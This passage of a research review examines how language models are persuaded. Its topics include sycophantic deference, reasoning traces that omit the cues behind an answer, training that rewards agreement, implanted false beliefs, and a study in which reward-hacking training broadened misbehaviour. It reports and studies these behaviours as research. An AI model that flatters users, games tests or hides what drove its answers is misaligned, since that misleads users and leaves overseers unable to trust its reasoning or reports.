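Models also resist other models' arguments better when they reason. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models argue for wrong answers to questions that a target model had answered correctly. Switching on the target's reasoning mode lowered its acceptance of wrong answers by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 when the persuader also sent its reasoning trace. But every argument supported a wrong answer, so this result again shows greater resistance to persuasion, not a better ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

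Zhao and colleagues also tested what made the persuader's trace convincing by replacing it with other text.

| What accompanied the persuader's message | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

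Padding worked almost as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better, so length was acting as a cue, as the number of reasons may have done for Chaiken's students. But the content mattered when it clashed with the message. Adding another model's reasoning, which probably often pointed to a different answer, made the message less persuasive than it was on its own.

Debates in which either side may be right can test whether reasoning models distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated causal questions on which they disagreed, and wrong answers became right far more often than the reverse. This is encouraging, but showing that reasoning was responsible would require a comparison in which the same models debate without it.

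Conversely, the theories predict that distraction should weaken arguments more than it weakens cues. No published study appears to have tested this on language models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) provides suitable distractions, such as irrelevant problems, a side task and facts in a shuffled order, but measures accuracy, not persuasion. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses long documents that match a question's topic and style without changing its correct answer. An experimenter could add either kind of material to a persuasive message, as long as the message itself stayed the same.

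### Can a trace replace thought-listing?

Psychologists often ask people to write down the thoughts they had while reading a message, then count how many concern the arguments and how many are favourable. A reasoning trace looks like a ready-made list of this kind, but the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. An experimenter can therefore edit the trace and see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with a list that a person writes afterwards.

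In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took questions about images on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They left the pressure in the prompt but replaced the model's reasoning trace with the correct one it had written without pressure. This corrected 79.2% of the deferential answers on mathematics problems, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The trace therefore had a larger effect on answers the model had to derive than on answers it could give directly. However, some of the recoveries may be copying, because a correct trace will often state the correct answer.

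A trace can also leave out the cue that changed the answer. According to Islam and colleagues, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that determine their conclusions, and that cues about the user's beliefs are among the least faithfully reported. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of such tests, describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That experiment used only one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer.

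These tests usually check whether the trace mentions the cue, and some researchers think this is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is [letter]" and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine an option it would otherwise have skipped. The trace could then accurately report that examination and the model's reasons for its answer without revealing why the model considered them.

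The omission matters either way for research on persuasion, which aims to find out whether the professor had an effect. The traces in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* are not much help with this. When reasoning removed deference, the most common kind of trace neither mentioned the suggestion nor gave the suggested option extra attention. Traces written with and without a suggestion also differed little in length, vocabulary and sentence structure.

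When a model reasoned and then deferred to the user, its trace often contained bad justifications. On factual questions, the most common flaw was that the trace supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the trace reached the suggested answer through an arithmetic mistake or an invented fact. On questions of opinion, the trace typically listed only the advantages of the suggested side. In one case, a novelist was disturbed to find that he enjoyed writing torture scenes that were crucial to his story. The user suggested that he should stop, and Qwen2.5 wrote a numbered list that focused on the harm of continuing, then agreed with the user.

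The study also decoded the leanings of three open models at ten points along their reasoning traces. In answers that were deferential both with and without reasoning, the leaning towards the suggestion grew as the trace went on, so the decision was not complete at the start. This is evidence against the view that the models were making up excuses for a decision they had already made. The analysis of flaws covered only traces that ended in deference, and ordinary mistaken reasoning may contain the same flaws.

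A trace can provide good evidence that a model examined an argument, for instance if it identifies the step that fails. It can't show that a cue had no effect, and its length is a poor measure of elaboration. Islam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between trace length and deference.

### How training can reward agreement

Models may defer partly because their training rewarded it. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to this process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Summarising later research, Shapira and colleagues report that both people and reward models give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user, so training can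 reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A standard reward model represents this as a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. Training raises the reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. At the mathematical optimum:

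new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and a model that used to agree 10% of the time now agrees 87% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Yang and colleagues cite a similar recent theoretical result, that training amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favours agreeing over correcting.

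The way people check answers could also make a model defer to them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a model whose answers people are more likely to check when they find them surprising. The model does best to shift its answers towards the user's existing beliefs where the chance of a check rises steeply with surprise, and to exaggerate where that chance levels off. This is a theory about incentives, and there needs to be evidence that training creates them.

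### Training models to resist

One remedy is to train models to keep their answers when users object. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this by training a model to give the same reply to a question whether or not the user has suggested an answer. But the suggestions in its training examples are all wrong, so a model could learn to ignore correct ones too.

Such over-correction does occur. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), users suggested the correct answer to 1,000 questions that models had got wrong. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. Prompting LLaMA 2 to reason step by step raised its acceptance to 75%, but did little to stop it accepting wrong suggestions, so the prompt seems mainly to have kept its threshold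 for accepting any suggestion low. Models trained with the study's own method, which rewards useful reasoning paths, accepted 65–80% of corrections and also resisted wrong suggestions well.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both resistance to pressure and updating on evidence in four small open models. To test resistance, they waited until a model answered correctly, then suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" To test updating, they waited until a model answered incorrectly, then gave it a reference note that supported the correct answer. Training against pressure reduced yielding in three of the models on all four sets of questions. In 9 of these 12 combinations of model and question set, it also reduced the model's use of evidence on at least one measure. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking test,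 where yielding fell by 33 percentage points and correction from a reference note fell by 54.

Instructing a model not to be sycophantic has a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues found that such instructions made models less likely to accept suggestions not only from users but also from sources described as reliable. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). Removing the small set of weights that most supported sycophancy in open models also made those models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Deference and useful updating seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms, which would explain why researchers find it hard to suppress only one.

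Even a method that eliminates deference to misleading hints may do so by raising the threshold for accepting any hint. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 500 maths problems, each once with a valid hint and once with a misleading one. When told to reason step by step, the model accepted every valid hint and 11.4% of the misleading ones. With a new method that evaluates the reasoning process, it accepted 88% of the valid hints and none of the misleading ones. After the usual correction for rates of 0 and 100%, discrimination (*d′*) is about 4.3 in both cases, while the threshold (*c*) rises from −0.9 to +1.0. Estimates of *d′* are imprecise at such extremes, but these show no improvement. The stricter threshold still raised accuracy from 84% to 90.5%, because GPT-5.1 could solve the problem itself after rejecting a hint.

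### Training models to accept and resist

The first major attempt to train both abilities together was persuasion-balanced training, which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with instructions to argue in different ways and to be either receptive or resistant. Each turn produced several alternative replies, so that a single question grew into a tree of possible conversations. They scored each reply by what it led to:

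score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0 + the scores of all the replies directly after it

A reply that wrongly gives way therefore scores badly because it leads to more wrong answers, and a reply that accepts a good correction scores well. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair, using equal numbers of pairs that called for acceptance and for resistance. They compared this with training on only one kind of pair. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

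| Training | False claims adopted | Trivia accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Trivia accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Acceptance only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resistance only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

Training for resistance alone protected the model best against false claims but made it much less accurate on average, though results varied widely between runs. Balanced training protected the model almost as well without reducing its accuracy.

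In a further test of discrimination, half of the challenges were correct and half were wrong, so a model that accepted or rejected all of them would score 50%. Three models averaged 48.9% before training, which suggests almost no discrimination, and 63.9% after balanced training, a modest improvement. If their errors were evenly split between the two kinds of challenge, *d′* rose to about 0.7.

The improvement may not have come from weighing arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether the trained models switched answers depended on how probable they considered their own answer and the proposed one, not on how confident the other speaker seemed. Ignoring the speaker's confidence is good, but a model can compare two answers to a trivia question without assessing the reasons given for them. The method should therefore help most when the model already partly knows the answer, and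 least when it has to rely on the argument.

Ma and colleagues later found that training on both pressure and evidence improved both abilities in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Their test is also easier than real persuasion, because all the wrong challenges were bare suggestions and all the evidence supported the right answer. A model could do well by accepting anything that looks like a reference note. Presentation may have mattered, since all four models made fewer corrections before training when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. To teach models to respond to argument quality, the training data would also need well-presented arguments for wrong answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) comes closer by training a model on competing responses that reach different answers and rewarding it for the correct final answer.

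Another approach is to teach the rule for updating instead of the right answer. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). A model that learned the rule well would change its beliefs by the right amount, not just in the right direction. But the rule needs accurate inputs, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) concludes that a model's beliefs limit what such training can achieve. A model that treats impossible statistics as probably genuine, or an unreliable source as usually right, can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be persuaded by a bad argument.

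## Do a model's changes of belief last and affect what it does?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that central-route changes of belief last longer, resist counter-arguments better and guide behaviour more than peripheral ones. *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) reviews the evidence for these claims in people, and Chaiken's ten-day follow-up adds modest support. For a language model, lasting longer could mean that a changed answer persists after later turns on other subjects. Resisting counter-arguments could mean that it persists after a message for the other side, and guiding behaviour could mean that the model's actions, such as the tools it uses or the code it writes, match its stated belief.

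Petty and Cacioppo's explanation for lasting change, which rests on memory, doesn't easily apply to language models. A conversation leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so any change of belief ends with the conversation unless a memory system or further training preserves it. During the conversation, the persuasive message usually stays in the context, where the model can use it for every answer. The model can reread a source's job title as easily as an argument, so there is no obvious reason for a change based on such a cue to fade sooner than one based on an argument.

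### Lasting through a conversation

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, come closest to comparing how long the two kinds of change last. They asked three small models for their position on controversial questions, such as whether to pursue research on climate geoengineering. They then presented a message arguing for the other side, asked again, inserted eight unrelated questions and answers, and asked a third time. Each message used one of five tactics. The table gives the share of changed positions that remained after the eight exchanges, calculated from the published figures.

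| Tactic | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Evidence | 77% | 94% | 100% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 77% | 87% | 99% |
| Urgency | 73% | 91% | 100% |
| Anchoring (an extreme demand, then a milder one) | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| No tactic | 64% | 85% | 99% |

Logic and evidence did slightly better than the other three tactics in Mistral Nemo (93% against 88% on average), but a gap that small could be due to chance. In GPT-4.1 nano there was almost no gap, and in Llama the belief changes barely faded.

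The experiment is a weak test of the theory, though. GPT-4.1 nano changed its position in 80% of trials with no tactic, and Llama in 87%, so many of the changes probably owed little to persuasion. A language model wrote the messages, and an appeal to authority may well have included reasons. Jeong and colleagues also didn't vary the quality of the arguments.

### Carrying a belief into the next conversation

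Some assistants write notes about their users and read them in later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in two such systems. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and praised a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant saved a note that the user preferred this method. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant wrote one with instructions to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

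Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the assistant had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. The assistants chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were most inclined to accept anyway. Better evidence comes from a test on one model, MiniMax-M3, in which editing the stored note lowered reliance on the claim by about six percentage points in both systems. That drop is substantial because the model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. The newer GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim much less often than GPT-5.5, in 15% of runs compared with 71% in one system and 13% compared with 53% in the other.

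Notes can also change the grounds for a belief. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that memory systems made models up to 40% more sycophantic than keeping the conversation in the context. They attribute this mainly to the systems extracting short snippets that preserve the user's misconception but lose the material that corrected it. Psychologists have reported a similar "sleeper effect" in people, in which a message from a doubtful source gains influence over time, supposedly because people forget the source. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce that effect, but a memory system can cause the forgetting directly by leaving the source out of the note.

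### Standing up to a challenge

Repeated pressure can make many models give up correct answers, but resisting change is not always right. A model that loses one reason for a belief should keep the belief if other reasons still support it, and change it if none do. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested both cases on ten open models. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate had priority, the one with the highest score.

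At first, the models chose the right candidate every time. Park and colleagues then withdrew the statement that one candidate had priority. When that candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, the models kept it only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, they correctly switched 93.1% of the time. The models seem to have treated the withdrawal largely as a cue to change the answer.

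When the models wrote a brief explanation first, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. In some explanations they treated B as disqualified, so part of the problem was that they misread what the withdrawal meant. Instructing models to review the remaining evidence helped less. In the five models given this instruction, the share of answers rightly kept rose by 8.6 points on this task and fell by 0.8 points on a set of logic problems. The models had not acquired these conclusions through persuasion, but the method would suit beliefs acquired that way.

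### Acting on a changed belief

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured models' stated beliefs and actions before and after four activities. In the first, two models debated opposite sides of a question. In the second, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another. Both activities covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the third, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in the fourth, it searched for material on the same subjects itself. Geng and colleagues then asked the models about political issues such as gun control.

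To measure changes in action, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
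| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Models' actions changed, but not always because their stated beliefs had. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 2% of its stated beliefs and 10% of its actions, so most of the changes in action had no matching change in belief. Some of the changes in action may be due to chance, since a model can choose a different tool when it repeats a task. During persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

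Geng and colleagues also compared five persuasion techniques: information, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, and elite cues (endorsements by high-status members of a group). Information is the closest to an argument, and elite cues are the clearest peripheral cue.

| Model | Beliefs changed, information | Beliefs changed, elite cues | Actions changed, information | Actions changed, elite cues |
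|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 64.4% | 43.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 15.1% | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8% | 42.2% | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Information changed more stated beliefs than elite cues did in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but not in the two open models. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, however, elite cues moved it slightly further (31.4 points against 29.4). Across GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the choice of technique reliably affected stated belief (p = .004) but not action (p = .98). If argument-led beliefs predicted behaviour better, information should have had an advantage in action too. But each technique was only an instruction to the persuading model, which may have mixed reasons with cues, and nobody controlled the quality of its arguments.

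The reading experiment gives some reason to doubt that specific arguments caused the shifts. Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its relevant passages. But Grok 4 changed its position in 77% of cases after reading only the ten closest sentences, so a few relevant passages were nearly enough for that model. Both tests also selected sentences by how close they were in meaning to the topic, whether or not they contained an argument.

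Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuasion affects unrelated work. Their agents spent 56% longer on web research after a persuasive message than after a neutral one. But the neutral message seems to have been the unusual condition, since research took an average of 83 seconds with no message, compared with 96 after persuasion and 61 after the neutral message. The effect was similar whether or not the persuasion had worked, so a changed belief probably didn't cause it.

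### How deep is a trained-in belief?

The most thorough tests of how firmly a model holds a belief come from researchers who implant false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's parameters, and training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false claim as true.

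They tested three properties of the implanted beliefs. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the implanted fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they warned the model that it had learned something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the falsehood, and had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns. To test internal representation, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and checked how the probes classified the implanted ones.

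Editing the model's parameters to implant falsehoods worked poorly. Prompting and training both led the model to use most of the falsehoods in related tasks, and the probes mostly classified them as true. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the falsehood, while the trained model usually defended it. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter set of probes on a smaller model, and these could still distinguish all but the most plausible trained-in falsehoods from real knowledge.

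A persuasive prompt resembles a persuasive message, so belief changes made in conversation may also spread to related tasks and then collapse when someone objects. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing prompt they could find for each falsehood, so their results don't show whether better arguments would have made the belief firmer. The trained-in beliefs lasted even though the model absorbed them from thousands of consistent documents without having to weigh a case for them, so durability doesn't prove that a belief came through the central route.

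Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, narrowed the gap between prompting and training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any new fact stated in a marked place in the prompt, using documents about thousands of false facts that were each stated there. On simple questions, the share of answers in which the model treated a new fact as its own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The model still abandoned these beliefs under pushback more often than beliefs trained in one at a time.

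Their measurements would be useful in persuasion research. When the original model went along with a false claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source of the claim. When it processed text that assumed the claim was true, its activations pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong". This suggests the model was using the claim without believing it, which an experimenter who looked only at its actions would miss.

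A model may pass all the behavioural tests for a belief without that belief having the expected effect in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task) as acceptable. The model endorsed this view, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. They then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. This kind of training can make a model misbehave more widely, and they expected that a model which saw cheating as acceptable might escape the effect. Instead, it scored worse for misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models without the implanted belief (0.25 to 0.36). Stating the same view in the prompt during the coding training prevented the wider misbehaviour.

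Implanting a new association worked better. A model trained on documents that linked reward hacking with judging acts by their consequences made such judgements more often once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that this kind of training can add associations but does not easily override old ones, though they tested only one model and one set of coding problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* raises the more general doubt that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

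### What the theories predict

No published study appears to have compared how long argument-led and cue-led changes last in language models while matching the changes for initial size and controlling argument quality. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that argument-led changes would last through more unrelated turns, withstand more counter-messages and affect a language model's actions more often. The heuristic-systematic model predicts the same when only one kind of processing occurs. Its bias pattern, in which a trusted source affects how a language model interprets ambiguous arguments, suggests an exception. Such a change should last almost as well as an argument-led one, because the language model has reasons to support it. Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel predicts no difference when the cue and the arguments are equally long, difficult and relevant.

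Because models can use anything still in their context, argument-led and cue-led changes may last equally well while the whole conversation remains available. If a memory system keeps only the conclusion, an argument-led change should lose any advantage, because the model can no longer use the reasons to answer an objection. Discrediting the source should undo a cue-led change more than an argument-led one, and refuting the argument should undo an argument-led change more.

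## How can an experiment separate reasoned from heuristic updating?

The experiment would cross three factors: the quality of an argument, a cue about its source, and how much the model reasons before it answers. This design follows the 1981 exam experiment but varies reasoning instead of involvement. The hardest part is deciding what makes an argument strong. No published study appears to have run the full design on language models with matched texts, though several have run parts of it.

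### What made the exam arguments strong?

Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they have mostly unfavourable ones. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objects that this defines an argument's quality by its persuasive effects. If supposedly strong arguments failed to persuade people who were thinking hard, the experimenter could conclude that the arguments had not been strong. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared discovering that strong arguments persuade careful readers to discovering that bachelors are unmarried.

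The objection applies to only part of the theory. By definition, strong arguments persuade people who think hard more than weak arguments do. But the 1981 experiment also found that this advantage shrinks among people who don't think hard, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The definition does leave open what the careful readers were responding to.

In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, analysed eighteen of the exam arguments, nine strong and nine weak. They answered standard questions about each inference, such as whether something else could explain the claimed effect. Some questions concerned argument strength, meaning how probable it was that the exam would have the effect, and others concerned valence, meaning how desirable the effect would be.

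| Share of answers that counted against the argument | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Would the exam have this effect? | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Would the effect be desirable? | 0% | 10.7% |

The strong arguments were better, but the outcomes they described were also more desirable. One strong argument was about higher starting salaries, while one weak argument was about more anxiety among students. A student who rejects the exam because it causes anxiety has not spotted any bad reasoning. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) finds the same problem in other studies, where some "weak" arguments described undesirable consequences and were therefore effectively arguments for the other side.

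Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had suggested that the classic materials mix argument strength with valence. Their participants noticed only the difference in valence. The 2002 study therefore varied only strength. Sixty Dutch students read about a new oral exam. Every version promised the same three benefits, but the weak version used faulty reasoning. For example, it cited a rise in grades at a university that had the exam but had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials.

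Argument strength made no difference to the students' attitudes, even when they would have to sit the exam themselves. With fifteen students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students' listed thoughts are better evidence, since only 2 of the 302 mentioned a flaw. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied strength, valence and involvement separately, and again only valence affected persuasion, regardless of involvement.

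The classic result may therefore show that people who think hard care about outcomes, but provide little evidence about whether they can tell good reasoning from bad. A language model tested on the exam messages could look like a central updater just because it prefers higher salaries to more anxiety.

### Arguments of known quality

Questions of fact avoid this problem, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on whether an outcome is desirable. The experimenter then needs a standard of argument quality that is independent of anyone's reaction to the argument.

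One method is to break a single inference and leave the rest of the text unchanged. In one of the exam arguments, grades rose by 31% at a university with the exam and by 8% at comparable universities without it. Changing the 8 to 31 means the figures no longer support the exam. The 2002 study isolated the reasoning less carefully, because it weakened one argument by citing a teacher instead of the education ministry, which changes a cue as well as the reasoning. O'Keefe expects people to catch some kinds of flaw and miss others, so an experiment should include several kinds.

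A second method is to use evidence with a likelihood ratio that the experimenter can calculate. Suppose a warehouse receives crates of bolts from two suppliers, North and South, and one crate in five comes from South. In a load test, 20% of North's bolts fail and 40% of South's do. A message argues that a certain crate came from South, because 8 of the 20 bolts tested from it failed. The likelihood ratio is:

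(0.4 ÷ 0.2)⁸ × (0.6 ÷ 0.8)¹² = 8.1

Changing one digit in the message, from 8 failures to 6, lowers the ratio to only 1.1, so the test provides almost no evidence. Half the messages should argue for North, where fewer failures make the better case, so that a model can't succeed just by favouring bigger numbers.

Shapira and colleagues are right that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turns out to be correct. It therefore doesn't matter that the crate in the strong version may still have come from North.

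A third method uses proofs or computer programs, because a proof checker or a set of tests can establish that one version works and another doesn't. However, a capable model may prove the theorem itself and accept it whichever proof it reads, so the experiment must use claims that the model can check but rarely settles alone. Proofs also can't be used to test sound arguments for false claims, whereas good evidence sometimes supports choosing the wrong supplier.

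Asking another language model to rate the arguments would be much easier, but its ratings may repeat the bias that the experiment is meant to detect. If both models mistake technical detail for rigour, the rater will rate the detailed arguments as strong, the recipient will be persuaded by them, and the result will look like central updating. Chen, Chen and Li found that models agree with one another about persuasive replies much more than they agree with people, so a shared bias is a real risk. According to *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), authority cues also bias models that act as judges.

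Using a model to polish the texts or match their style also risks losing details. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a model retell a short news article 100 times, each time working from the previous version. On average, 8.8 of the original 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Hedges, quotations and other evidential details disappeared early, yet people rated the resulting text as more credible. A single rewrite would do far less damage, but the experimenter should still compare the versions line by line.

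### A cue of known value

The cue should also have a known value. In the warehouse example, the prompt can add that an inspector thinks the crate came from South, and that this inspector correctly identifies the supplier of 80% of crates from either supplier. That opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the inspector is correct for only 50% of crates, the ratio is 1 and the opinion should not change the model's belief. The two cues again differ by one digit, so they match in length and wording.

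A model that applies Bayes' rule would start with a 20% probability that the crate came from South and update it to these values. The shift in log-odds is in brackets.

| Test result | Inspector right 80% of the time | Inspector right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 bolts failed | 89% (3.48) | 67% (2.09) |
| 6 of 20 bolts failed | 53% (1.52) | 22% (0.13) |

The better test result adds 1.96 whichever inspector gives an opinion, and the better inspector adds 1.39 whichever test result the model reads. The two effects can be added like this only if the inspector hasn't seen the test result, so that the opinion is separate evidence, and if the result comes from the warehouse's own records. If the model knew the result only from the inspector, it should discount the result when the inspector is unreliable, as in Hahn and colleagues' account of testimony.

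Shapira and colleagues have already used sources with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%, and models adopted their answers more often as the stated accuracy rose. But the questions were multiple-choice. With ten options, a source that is right half the time names any particular wrong answer only about one time in eighteen, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A 50% source gives no information only when there are two options. In that case, a 20% source should push the model towards the opposite answer, which makes a useful extra test.

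We don't know how much a job title should count as evidence, but an experimenter can still test its effect by changing the title while keeping the source's stated accuracy fixed. A professor who judges half of these crates correctly should change the model's belief no more than a student with the same record.

The experiment should pair every argument with every source, so that no source always has the better case. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) did something similar in *What Counts as Evidence?* with two sources who disagreed. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The experiment should also vary the order of the statements and the position of the answers.

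The topics should be new, because researchers have published the exam messages with their "strong" and "weak" labels, and a model may have learned both during training. A scenario about an invented warehouse avoids this problem, and the same structure works for many other subjects, such as lost luggage or polluted rivers.

### Reasoning, controls and checks

Switching a model's reasoning mode on or off is the simplest way to vary elaboration, since the prompt stays the same. In *DERELAB* (2026), a set of generated reasoning problems, most models showed confirmation bias when new evidence conflicted with their current belief, and extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. Any limit on reasoning length must let the model finish, because Lee's short limit usually cut the reasoning off. To check separately that reasoning helps, the experimenter can give the model test results on other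 topics, with no source and no one arguing for a conclusion, and see whether its probabilities are more accurate with reasoning on.

The eight combinations of argument, cue and reasoning need four controls, each run with reasoning on and off:

| Control | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|
| The question again, with no message | Answers can drift when someone repeats a question |
| A bare claim with no source | Merely mentioning an answer can make it more likely |
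| A bare claim from each inspector | It gives the cue's effect when the model has no argument to weigh |
| A bare claim with irrelevant text as long as the argument | Length can work as a cue |

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* uses similar comparisons to measure drift, the effect of anonymous disagreement and the extra effect of an expert label separately. The irrelevant text matters because it can itself change a model's choices. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding such text cut the effect of presentation order on Qwen3.5-27B's choices from 42 percentage points to 16.

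The experimenter also has to know whether the model can find the flaw. To test this, the experimenter should show the model one argument in a separate conversation and ask whether any step fails. The test should include sound arguments as well as flawed ones, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Asking in the same conversation as the main experiment would change the result. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts before the final question, the effect on Qwen3.5-27B of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 point to 26.

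Shapira and colleagues devised a good check for instructions that seem to have no effect. To test whether models had registered who would see their answers, they added a small game in which one option earned points only if the user saw the reply. A model that plays correctly has registered the instruction, even if its factual answers don't change. A similar game could test whether a model has registered the inspector's accuracy, for example by having it bet on the inspector's next verdict.

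Each prompt needs several runs, because some models often change their answers between runs. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) asked three small models the same questions three times. Qwen3-8B chose the same answer every time in 98% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 49%. Models should also run with the same sampling settings, since several differences between these two shrank once Guo and Cui matched the settings.

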